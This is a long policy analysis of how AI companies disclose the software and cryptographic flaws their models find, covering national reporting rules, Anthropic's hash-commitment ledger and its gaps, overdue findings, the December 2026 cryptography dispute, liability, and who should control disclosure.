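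China's rules encourage people who find flaws in other companies' products to tell the state, but set no deadline. A finder in China may not publish attack code, normally has to wait for the vendor's fix before disclosing the flaw publicly, and may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the vendor. A Chinese AI company that found a flaw in an American firm's software could therefore report it to that firm, but probably couldn't take it to CERT/CC if the firm didn't answer.

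The ministry can penalize a company for not reporting a flaw to it, even when reporting is only encouraged. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, and, as is customary, first reported it to the library's maintainer, the Apache Software Foundation. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because Alibaba hadn't promptly told it as well, according to Chinese press reports cited by Reuters.

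An American operator with no business in China has no duty under these rules. But if Claude finds a flaw in a Chinese company's router and Anthropic tells the company, the company has two days to report it to the ministry. Anthropic can't prevent this by asking for an embargo. It could delay its report or leave out the working exploit, but either would also slow the repair. Microsoft faced the same problem and reduced its advance notices to firms in countries with such laws.

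The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires reports in fewer cases. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to report a flaw in their products once they learn that attackers are using it. They must send a national response team and the EU agency ENISA a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

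| Rule | Who must report | What, and how soon | An AI company that finds a flaw in someone else's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June 2026 | Nobody | Sharing is voluntary | May share it |
| Chinese rules, 2021 | Vendors | Any flaw in their own products, within two days | No deadline for telling the state; if in China, may not tell foreigners except the vendor |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers selling in the EU | Flaws that attackers are using, within 24 hours | No duty; may report voluntarily |

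Under the EU law, an AI company that sells an app customers install is a manufacturer and must report attacks on flaws in that app. It doesn't have to report the tens of thousands of candidate flaws its models find in other people's code. But if it tells a vendor that attackers are using one of those flaws, the vendor has 24 hours to report it. That is much shorter than the 7 days Anthropic and Project Zero allow before publishing such a flaw, but the EU report goes only to officials at first.

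In an open letter in October 2023, while the law was still a draft, several dozen security specialists objected to this part of it. They warned that dozens of government agencies might gain access to a running list of unfixed flaws, which spies could steal or the agencies could misuse. They wanted an explicit ban on using the reports for surveillance or attack. The final law doesn't contain that ban, but it lets a national team delay passing on a report for security reasons, which reduces the number of copies.

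### When there is no patch

Most flaws in encryption software are ordinary bugs. Heartbleed leaked data from a server's memory, and a small change to the code fixed it. A weakness in the mathematics is harder to fix because it affects every product that uses the method, however well the code is written. Their owners have to replace the method, which can mean new keys, new certificates and sometimes new hardware.

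The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test of whether there is enough time to replace encryption before attackers can break it. If data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and attackers will be able to break it in *z* years, there is too little time if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*. A clinic that must protect its records for ten years and needs three years to change its systems is safe only if the old encryption holds for at least 13. Attackers can record the clinic's traffic today and read it later, so new encryption in year three doesn't protect what the clinic sent in year two. A 30-day or 90-day disclosure deadline does little to address this problem.

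HAWK was an easy case because nobody was relying on it yet. It was a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It was also a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described an attack found by Mythos Preview working with one researcher. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in computing. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, which is measured in bits. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

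Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Publication did not harm users and saved them from adopting a weak standard. Other cryptographers could also confirm the result quickly. Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that an attack like this one comes with code that anyone can run to see whether it recovers the keys, at least for a weaker version of the scheme. It is harder to check claims of a modest speed-up, such as Anthropic's second result, on a shortened version of the common cipher AES.

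In a passage reposted by Willison (2026), Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing replacements for its older methods. He added that this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptography depends on.

### The dispute of December 2026

The harder case involves encryption methods that people already use. VandeHei said that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

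The public first heard of this on 2 December, when ONCD (the White House's cyber office), NSA, and CISA announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told them in its guidance to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites widely use.

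Readers had trouble telling how worried to be, partly because Anthropic had published another discovery two days earlier, on 30 November. It was a theoretical attack on some of the new quantum-resistant methods, and it would need a quantum computer far beyond anything that exists. The discoveries in the government's statement were separate, and neither the government nor the companies named the standards they affected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the speculation that resulted, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply.

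*The New York Times* then reported, according to a summary on the news site Digg, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also writes that the administration asked the companies to pause, but it is unclear, he writes, whether all of them did. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption.

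Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) responded on 5 December with a joint statement that neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "the underlying mathematics" of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had also restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than before. Even this schedule, which is fast for such a replacement, is far longer than any disclosure deadline.

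On 8 December the NSA responded to the reports by saying that it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it didn't say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The NSA's statement and the reports of a request could both be true, because a pause in one branch of research needn't slow AI as a whole. Two news organisations have reported the request and the agency hasn't directly denied it, so it probably happened in some form. There is much less evidence about its terms or whether anyone complied.

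Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, had published the main argument against a pause the day before the companies' statement. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she supports careful disclosure and closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers. She accepts that people may need time to judge a discovery and replace what it affects, but she opposes slowing the research because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She also thinks encryption earns trust by surviving attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

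The officials have reason to fear theft, because a company that works out an attack creates something for spies to steal. A pause helps if rivals would need years to find the attack on their own and the company can't keep it safe. It does harm if rivals are close to finding it, because defenders then learn less about a danger that is coming anyway. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which supports Goldwasser's side. But these companies have two of the strongest sets of models in the world, and they haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses, so their results are weak evidence of how soon others would find such weaknesses.

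Naming an affected standard would show attackers where to look, but withholding the name means that owners don't know which systems to replace first. The NSA could partly avoid this problem because replacements already exist, so it could tell everyone to move to them without explaining what was wrong. But by stating that the new standards don't share the weaknesses, the companies still showed attackers that they should look among the older methods.

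### Should a government hear first?

Melissa Hathaway, who led cybersecurity work for Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama, has called for states to lead the coordination of AI-found flaws. Unlike operators and volunteer coordinators, governments can order their own agencies to install a fix, bring competing companies together and warn a whole country at once. When the NSA called for faster upgrades on 2 December, eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day. VandeHei considers the NSA the only US agency with the staff and skill to handle a sudden failure of encryption.

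A government may also run the vulnerable system itself. In February 2017 researchers privately told the chipmaker Infineon that its software produced weak encryption keys. Estonia, which had issued about 750,000 identity cards with the faulty chips, didn't learn of the problem until the end of August. It suspended the affected certificates in November and let people update their cards online. Telling Estonia in February would have given it six more months for preparations that no vendor could have made on its behalf.

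For an ordinary software flaw, though, a government that hears first usually can't do much until the maintainer has written a fix. Telling it early adds another place from which the flaw could leak, and possibly another attacker. The risk grows with the number of flaws held, since a clearinghouse that collected findings from every operator would be one of the most valuable targets in the world. Governments don't always protect their secrets well. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that someone had hacked an unclassified intelligence system belonging to the CIA and the director of national intelligence's office.

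People everywhere use Linux and curl, so if Anthropic tells the US government about flaws in them before anyone else, authorities in China, the EU and India can ask their own operators for the same privilege. Each state would then know about flaws that endanger the others' citizens. Hathaway's approach would work best if states agreed to use shared findings only for defence, but such a promise is hard to verify when the same agency handles both defence and offence.

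The case for telling a government is much stronger when the flaw is in the mathematics of encryption, because there may be no single maintainer to tell and only a state can push a whole economy to replace its encryption. IBM's handling of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, shows both the benefit and the drawback. Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed in 1994 that the company had discovered the technique two decades earlier. IBM designed the US Data Encryption Standard to resist it, but kept the technique secret after discussions with the NSA, partly to preserve America's advantage over other countries. The standard's users were protected without knowing why, while designers elsewhere went on producing ciphers that the technique could break, until the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990.

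The NSA and IBM kept that secret for about 15 years, when few people outside governments worked on such problems. An operator can't count on a secret lasting that long now, so it has reason to agree on a publication date with the government when it first shares a weakness. It could also ask for a written promise that the government will use the information only for defense. While sharing remains voluntary, the operator can at least refuse to give working attack code to an agency that won't make that promise.

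## How outsiders can check what an operator did

An operator makes most of its disclosure decisions while the flaws are still secret, so outsiders have to rely on whatever evidence it leaves. A disclosure programme is accountable if they can use that evidence to answer four questions:

- What did the operator find?
- When did it report each flaw?
- Did it keep to its own rules?
- Who answers for a failure?

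Anthropic announced thousands of serious flaws when it launched Project Glasswing, but in April 2026 outsiders had little evidence about the programme. VulnCheck, a firm that sells information about software flaws, searched the CVE records and found 40 credited to Anthropic's researchers and their partners, only one of which was explicitly tied to Glasswing. On 22 May Anthropic opened a public ledger that keeps some of its findings secret for now but lets readers check them later.

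### How the ledger works

The ledger consists of hash commitments. An operator publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of a text while the text is still secret. Once the text is public, readers can check whether it matches the hash.

In a toy version, the operator numbers the letters from a = 1 to z = 26, multiplies each letter's number by its position in the word, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. If it finds a flaw on 1 March and rates it "high", the sum is 8×1 + 9×2 + 7×3 + 8×4 = 79, so it publishes "1 March, 79". In June it reveals the word, and anyone can repeat the sum. If it revealed "low" instead, the sum would be 111, and readers would know that the rating had changed because the last two digits, 11, wouldn't match the published 79.

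This toy hash would be useless in practice. It has only 100 possible results, so a cheat could easily find another word that gives 79. In March, a reader could also try all four severity ratings and discover the secret early.

Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, a standard hash function whose output is usually written as 128 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same output. To keep people from guessing the hashed text, the company hashes a whole document instead of one word. Anthropic says the document includes the project, the flaw's location in the code, a description of it, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a separate hash of the demonstration code. The document follows a strict format because one extra space would change the hash completely.

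The public sees more at each stage:

1. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. The newest entry in the November version began 7a7d464d009b and had the date 1 November.
2. After the report goes out, the ledger adds its status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
3. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the project and normally publishes the hashed document. Anyone can download it, run SHA-3-512 on it and compare the result with the ledger.

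If a document's hash matches the one published earlier, the document existed in exactly that form when the earlier hash appeared. This makes it hard to alter the record unnoticed. For example, if an outside security firm lowers a severity rating after the hash is published, the published page shows both the original rating and the new one.

### What a matching hash can't show

A hash can't show that the ledger is complete. Garrity of VulnCheck pointed out in June, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, that it lacked a FreeBSD flaw, the only one with a CVE number in Anthropic's launch report on Glasswing. The flaw was on the dashboard by November. Garrity could notice the omission only because the flaw was already public. Outsiders would have no way to notice that a finding was missing if Anthropic had never mentioned it.

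Withdrawn entries are also hard to check. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the hash stays in the ledger but the document remains secret. The company may have retracted the finding, learned that others already knew of the flaw, or edited the document and committed the new version separately. A dishonest operator could commit one version rated "high" and another rated "low", then reveal whichever later looked better and withdraw the other. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, but it had withdrawn 419 entries by November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

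The ledger's dates are less reliable than they first appeared. In May, Anthropic described the ledger as a way to prove a finding's "existence and commitment date". Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* said the company published each hash "immediately as proof of possession" once an outside firm had validated the finding. But Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger then went without an update until about the end of August. He also found that the stated reveal dates didn't match the dates when the details appeared.

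Anthropic now warns that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. So an entry dated 1 August might have first appeared in October. The hash would still prove that the document hadn't changed since October, but readers would have to trust Anthropic that it existed on 1 August.

Outsiders can save copies of what an operator publishes to prove that it existed by a certain date. The day after the launch, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle posted the headline figures from Anthropic's dashboard to the oss-security mailing list, where the company couldn't alter them. With saved copies of the ledger, outsiders could also detect any hash that later disappeared. Anthropic could go further by sending each new hash to an independent public log immediately after computing it. Such logs already exist for website certificates.

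Even an accurately dated hash wouldn't prove when the maintainer received the report. The maintainer can check the date of receipt against the original e-mail, but other readers have to trust either the operator or the maintainer.

A hash also doesn't show that the severity rating was fair. In September Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that serious. This gap is much wider than the one between Claude and the outside firms. It doesn't show who was right. Maintainers know how people use their software, but they may also prefer a less alarming rating. Anthropic doesn't publish the individual scores behind its ratings, such as whether an attacker needs to log in first, so readers can't tell which factors they disagree on.

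On 2 November Anthropic counted 629 patched flaws, but VulnCheck found only 217 marked as fixed in the ledger. This may be because many patched flaws are still in the waiting period before Anthropic publishes the details.

VulnCheck also misread the ledger's "duplicate" label. Anthropic uses it when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug, and marks an entry as withdrawn if somebody else already knew about the flaw. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November (1,654 elsewhere in the same article), and took the rise as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. The rise is instead evidence of poor record-keeping at Anthropic.

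Until Anthropic reveals a finding, readers have only a hash and the company's totals. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called it a big problem that the company withheld details and just said "trust us". The ledger lets readers check the company's claims later, one finding at a time, but gives them little evidence while the flaws are most dangerous.

### Naming the vendor at the start

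In July 2025, Project Zero started Reporting Transparency, a list of pending reports that names the vendor and product from the start, but not the flaw. A vendor that had received no such report could object at once, which a maintainer can't do with an anonymous hash.

The list's main purpose is to help companies that build products on other people's code. Willis hoped that a phone maker, for instance, would see that its chip supplier had received a report and start asking about the fix. He also wanted the public to be able to follow a fix from the first report to a user's device. That has worked less well. By 3 November, 57 flaws on Google Project Zero's 2026 list had moved to the table of resolved reports, but the team knew for only 11 of them when a fix had first reached a user's device.

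One objection is that the list guides attackers. Willis replied that it is "an alert, not a blueprint", since it includes no technical details. Google Project Zero had similarly argued earlier that all complex software has flaws, so an attacker learns little from hearing that someone has reported one in Android's media server.

That reply was more convincing when searching for flaws was slow and expensive. The November list names libhevc, openh264 and libgav1, which are video libraries with public code. An attacker with a capable model could search one of them cheaply, knowing from the list that there is something to find. They might search popular video libraries anyway, so the list may only change which ones they search first. But if Anthropic published a similar list of 680 projects, many of them run by volunteers, it would point attackers to far more software whose maintainers can't respond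 quickly.

Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, also worried that naming a product without giving the severity could cause needless panic, and that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors. A reader replied that half the flaws then listed were in Google's own products. But on 3 November, only three of the 44 pending reports were about Google software, and 33 were about Apple software.

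The same page also shows six flaws that were past their deadlines without a fix, five of them in Android or Google's Pixel phones. The team had reported the two oldest on 17 March, 231 days earlier.

| | Anthropic's ledger | Project Zero's list |
|---|---|---|
| Public while the flaw is secret | A hash and a date, then status, severity ratings and discovery date | Vendor, product, report date and deadline |
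| Can readers see that a deadline has passed? | Not reliably, because the report date isn't shown | Yes |
| Can readers check the original finding for later changes? | Yes, once Anthropic publishes the document | No |
| Help to attackers | Very little | Tells them which product to search |

Project Zero also makes its exceptions easy to check. It labels reports it publishes after a missed deadline and lists each flaw that received a long extension, along with the number of days. In its policy, Anthropic promises only to communicate adjustments and the reasons for them "as appropriate".

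### The overdue findings

On 9 June Garrity counted ten findings in Anthropic's ledger that had passed the 90-day deadline and were still unpublished. Another 168 would reach the deadline within 30 days. He called the following month the real test of whether Anthropic would follow its policy. Anthropic didn't update the ledger until about the end of August, so it published none of the 168 there on time.

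The June count may be too high. The 90 days start when the flaw is reported to the maintainer, but Garrity didn't say which date he counted from. If he used the commitment date, which can be earlier, some of the ten may not have been late.

On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still unpublished after the deadline in its existing policy, and gave the maintainers 30 more days. It didn't say how many flaws were overdue, how late they were or why it had held them back. Zorz noted that the deadline that had passed was three times as long as the one Anthropic was about to adopt.

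The argument that Anthropic broke its own rule rests on the policy's main sentence. In June, as Garrity quoted it, the company wrote "we aim to share details publicly" and set the deadline at 90 days or the release of a patch, whichever came first. The policy allowed a 14-day extension if a maintainer was making progress, which would have moved the deadline to day 104. It didn't allow 30 extra days for every overdue serious flaw, whether or not the maintainer was working on it.

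The case for restraint rests partly on Anthropic's qualifications. "Aim to" describes a goal, and Anthropic reserved the right to change deadlines in extenuating circumstances. It also said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If a maintainer patched a flaw on day 80, those details could properly stay private until day 125, although Anthropic should still have published something by day 80. Publishing a batch of serious, unpatched flaws would also have endangered the users of every affected project, and many of the maintainers were already overloaded.

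The qualifications are broad enough that Anthropic probably didn't break the letter of its policy, but they don't explain months of silence. In the current policy, Anthropic gives events beyond its control and unusually complex repairs as examples of extenuating circumstances, and promises to communicate adjustments. Anthropic said in November that only the timelines had changed, so the earlier version presumably contained similar language. An overloaded maintainer might well qualify for more time, but Anthropic would have had to decide that and tell the maintainer before the deadline, rather than announce a general extension after it.

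A policy this flexible also loses some of the benefit of a deadline. If nothing happens on day 90, a maintainer has less reason to expect publication on day 30 under the new rules. The extra 30 days end in mid-December at the earliest, and Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether publication starts then or on 1 January. Even a monthly count of overdue findings, with the reasons for each delay, would let outsiders tell whether the operator was delaying deliberately or neglecting the findings, without naming any projects.

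### Tying a decision to its evidence

Syed and Khan propose a system that would record who decided what to do with findings, which a ledger of findings doesn't do. Their paper is named after PHP2Shell, a case involving two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The PHP Foundation released fixes in October 2026. Researchers had used AI to help investigate the flaws and develop exploits. Amazon's cloud business reported attempted attacks from before the flaws became public, but it was uncertain whether they succeeded on real systems.

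In the proposed system, a person approves one specific action. The approval specifies the evidence (identified by its hash), the recipients, the exact text and an expiry date. If any of these changes, the approval lapses and software blocks the action. Suppose a reviewer approves a private report to PHP's maintainers on Monday, and an AI agent adds a hosting company to the list of recipients on Tuesday. The report can't go to the hosting company until a person approves the new list.

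Other organisations test the flaw independently. In the strictest test, the attack must work on the vulnerable software and fail on both a harmless comparison and a fixed version. A private report can require less evidence than publication, since a fix may not exist yet. AI systems may summarise evidence, suggest recipients and draft fixes, but they can't sign as a person, change an embargo or publish a CVE record.

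A system in which maintainers signed receipts for reports could fill some of the gaps in Anthropic's ledger. Outsiders could later confirm the date of a report without relying on the operator alone, and they would know who had approved publication. But an operator could still leave a finding out of the system, and organisations that test a flaw independently can all make the same mistake.

Syed and Khan's perfect score on 675 made-up cases covers only the software that enforces the rules, and they wrote both the rules and the cases. They started with 27 types of case, one that should pass and 26 that should fail, and made 25 copies of each with different identities. When they removed one safeguard at a time, 25 to 75 invalid cases got through, or one to three of the 26 invalid types. The result is therefore closer to 27 successful tests than to 675.

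The paper acknowledges that PHP's maintainers didn't use the system, and that nobody knows whether it would reduce attacks or how much it would slow down reports.

### Who could be liable

A record of who approved a decision doesn't determine who pays for the damage if it goes wrong. VulnCheck had linked 442 CVE records to Anthropic by November and found that attackers had exploited two of the flaws. One was in Ghost, a publishing platform, and let strangers read a website's database. VulnCheck doesn't say whether the attacks began before or after the fix. If they began before it, a victim might ask whether Anthropic and Ghost had acted quickly enough, but if they began later, the website's owner might have been slow to update.

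Suppose an operator keeps a flaw secret for 200 days, and an attacker finds it independently and uses it to break into a hospital's systems. To win a negligence suit in the US, the hospital would generally have to show that the operator owed it a duty of care and that the delay caused the harm. Courts don't usually require people to warn strangers about a danger they didn't create. The operator could also blame the attacker, the vendor that wrote the faulty code or the hospital's own security.

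The hospital might use a published disclosure policy to argue that the operator had taken on the job of warning people and done it carelessly. It would usually need to show that someone relied on the policy's promise or that the operator had increased the risk. Phrases such as "aim to" make reliance harder to prove. A hash commitment could also help the hospital by showing that the operator knew about the flaw by a certain date. This gives a cautious operator a legal reason to keep a less complete ledger.

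If the operator instead publishes an unfixed flaw at its deadline and attackers use the details, a claim by the hospital over an accurate advisory would be hard to win, because the US Constitution protects much truthful publication, including technical information. Publishing working attack code would be riskier, especially if there were evidence that the publisher meant to help criminals. An organisation that leaked a flaw after promising to keep it secret could also be sued for breach of contract, though probably by the operator rather than the hospital.

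Vendors are a more natural target because they made the product, but software licences often limit what customers can claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make such claims easier for individuals. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers may have to compensate people for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defect, including a failure to provide security updates within their control. A patient harmed by the attack on the hospital might have a claim, but the hospital couldn't use the directive to recover its own business losses.

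The directive excludes free software that people develop outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who never read Anthropic's report would not be liable under the directive, but a company that sold a product containing the same code could be. The directive doesn't make a finder liable just for keeping quiet about a flaw in someone else's software.

Neither US negligence law nor the directive sets a deadline for operators to report the flaws they find. A court that accepted a duty to warn would have to decide how long an operator could wait, and it could look at the industry's usual practice. The 30-day deadlines that operators are now adopting might then become evidence against an operator that waited 200 days.

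## Should the operator of the AI system decide?

No law sets a deadline for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to report the flaws they find, so they write their own rules and can change them. People who favour leaving the decision with operators can argue that finders have always made it, that operators know the most about their own findings, that they can act fast, and that nobody else is ready to take over.

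### A right that finders already had

Kellermann did not need anyone's permission to decide whom to tell about Dirty Pipe. Finders have this freedom for good reason, because vendors often left flaws unfixed when they could keep them quiet.

Finders have used this freedom even when a flaw endangered the whole internet. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found such a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into the addresses computers use. Nobody had appointed him to decide who should hear about it. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, recalls helping him gather the people needed to coordinate the response. Kaminsky also begged other researchers not to speculate in public until users had installed the patches, but a security firm accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches shipped.

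Extending this custom to an AI company is a problem because many people used to share the right to decide. A finder who chose badly mishandled one flaw, and someone else could handle the next one better. In about a year, Anthropic reported more than twice as many flaws as Project Zero had recorded in eleven years. The custom also never covered some of the operator's choices. Each time Anthropic picks the next candidate for review, it decides which program's users will wait. Kellermann didn't have to make that choice because he had only one flaw, in Linux.

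A defender of operators can answer that somebody has to choose the order of disclosure, and that vendors can intimidate a lone researcher more easily than a large company. The second point is a real advantage, and the custom of letting the finder decide does support an operator's right to publish when a vendor objects. It gives much weaker support to letting operators decide which strangers get protection first, because individual finders never had that power on anything like this scale.

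### Knowledge, speed and the lack of anyone else

Before the first report goes out, only the operator and the firms it hires know what flaws the AI system has found. The operator can see that ten flaws have the same cause, or that its model found one in minutes and another in days. An outside body would need all of this information to decide equally well who should be told and when.

But an operator knows much less about the people who depend on the software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* notes that models do best on software resembling their training data, such as browsers, the Linux kernel and popular open-source projects. They are probably weaker on medical-device firmware, industrial control systems and regional banking software. An attacker who knows one of those fields could use a model to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers don't know to look for. Anthropic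 can consult maintainers, and usually defers to them on severity, but only after it decides to contact them. The essay recommends giving specialists in these fields access to the model, which would bring in their knowledge earlier.

An operator can also report a flaw immediately after confirming it, while a group may argue for months. An outside security audit of PHP in 2024 found signs of one of the two PHP2Shell flaws. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, the security team worked by consensus and feared that every possible fix would cause new problems. Work stopped and restarted repeatedly. In August 2026, reports from researchers using AI made the danger clear, and PHP released fixes 71 days after the first report.

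Those researchers supplied the evidence that prompted PHP to act, but the maintainers led the repair. When one company acts quickly and alone, it may protect its own customers while putting everyone else at greater risk. Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, had received the PHP patch early under embargo. On 21 October it released packages containing the fix more than six hours before the planned publication. Moussouris quotes its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, as saying that he decided to release them after attacks had begun. The PHP Foundation objected that it had found no working public exploit, and that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else waited for it. Both could be right, since attackers can use an exploit without publishing it.

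Acting fast is safer if everyone has agreed beforehand what counts as an emergency and who declares one. Anthropic's seven-day target for flaws that attackers are already exploiting partly sets such a rule, but Anthropic decides whether the evidence of an attack is credible.

The claim that nobody else is ready has some support. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, describes Anthropic as "behaving like a regulator" because governments have adopted AI faster than they have built ways to oversee it. Rostoum writes that the companies may not want this authority, but someone has to exercise it. CISA's small staff and the unanswered questions about the US government's clearinghouse also lend the claim some support.

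Still, the fact that operators decide today for lack of alternatives doesn't mean they should decide next year. That lack can also perpetuate itself, because a coordinator that receives few findings gets little practice at handling many. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of Akrites, the Linux Foundation's new response team, told Infosecurity Magazine in August that he had received thousands of reports in two months, before Akrites's platform was running. Sending every unfixed flaw to an untested platform would be reckless, but an operator could begin by letting Akrites decide what to do about maintainers who don't reply.

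### The objections to one company choosing

The Schneier on Security essay objects that Anthropic, a private company, is deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first. Anthropic will miss things, and if the affected software runs a hospital or a power grid, people who had no say in the decision will suffer the consequences.

Users can't consent to how a flaw is handled if they mustn't know about it, and they never consented to Kellermann's decisions either. But they could have a say in the rules, because debating deadlines doesn't reveal any flaws. Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports most often, whose interests differ from those of a hospital waiting for their patches. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that OpenAI has asked a wider group (maintainers, researchers and the organisations that run affected systems) to comment on how long secrecy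 should last and how widely to give advance notice.

Putting one company in charge also means that a single mistake can affect every flaw. Suppose 1,000 finders each hold one flaw, and each independently has a 5% chance of choosing a disastrously long embargo. About 50 flaws will get such an embargo, and the number will rarely be far from that. If a single operator with the same 5% chance of error chooses one embargo length for all 1,000, there is a 95% chance that no flaw will be embargoed for that long and a 5% chance that all of them will.

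The average is 50 in both cases, so the single operator is worse only if damage grows faster than the number of flaws. Damage probably does grow faster, because response teams have limited staff. If they can handle 100 emergencies at once, they can cope with the scattered mistakes, but one bad rule would leave 900 flaws unattended.

A single operator can at least correct a bad rule everywhere at once, whereas 1,000 finders would each have to learn that the rule is bad. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and outsiders can see little of what an operator does while its findings are secret.

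Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos relieved the public but did not protect it, because no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model. Another lab's leaders might prefer to release their model quickly. They might also publish its weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run it, and nobody could then withdraw it. The essay proposes licensing the largest training runs and empowering regulators to test models and pause their release.

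These remedies would do little about disclosure. A company that couldn't release a model could still run it on other people's code, and would then know about thousands of flaws with no more duty to report them than before. A law on disclosure would need to cover the findings themselves, for instance by limiting the time between confirming a flaw and reporting it. But an operator might then confirm fewer flaws to avoid the deadline.

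Perhaps the best reply to these objections is that no company will keep this power for long. CEPA expects the ability to find flaws to spread, as earlier offensive capabilities did. According to the Schneier on Security essay, the security firm Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a flaw is easier to find once somebody has announced it.

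The PHP case is better evidence, because none of the three organizations that reported the flaw could have kept it from PHP by staying silent. The security firm Calif, using an OpenAI model, reported the first flaw on 11 August, and another firm, Wiz, followed on 24 August. On 18 September, OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause, along with more ways to attack it.

Having more finders reduces any one operator's control but makes secrecy harder to keep. Moussouris notes that each additional finder joins the embargo and raises the odds of a leak. Lorenc has said that his team found the PHP flaws in one night with a leading model, after a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming. As more companies make these choices, secrecy depends more on the least careful of them, which is close to what Just Security warned about. An operator only months ahead of its rivals still controls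 the order of a long queue of flaws during those months. It will probably lose its power over a flaw in popular software sooner than its power over thousands of flaws in obscure software.

### Competitors, customers and its own products

An operator's model may find a flaw in the operator's own product, a customer's or a competitor's. If the product is a competitor's, the operator may be tempted to exaggerate the flaw and publish it at an embarrassing moment. When Google's Project Zero reports flaws to Apple, its fixed publication date is a good defence against suspicion of this, but it doesn't address Google's choice to examine Apple's software.

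An operator may be too lenient with its customers. Quartz (2026) reported that members of Project Glasswing search their own products with Anthropic's model and may share the findings at their own discretion. When Anthropic searches a volunteer's code, the volunteer gets a deadline. The treatment differs because of who found the flaw, since vendors have never had to publish flaws they find in their own products. But Anthropic gave the members access to a model it withheld from others, and it could have made a deadline a condition of that access.

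Anthropic gives itself even more leeway. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks outsiders who find a flaw in its online systems to tell nobody else until the company notifies them in writing. It sets no deadline for that notice, so a researcher who followed the policy could wait indefinitely, even though the policy also says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Anthropic should usually need less time than a volunteer does, because it can repair its own servers without waiting for users to install anything. The policy dates from February 2025, before the company began reporting flaws in bulk. Anthropic could remove the double standard by applying its new 30- and 45-day limits to itself.

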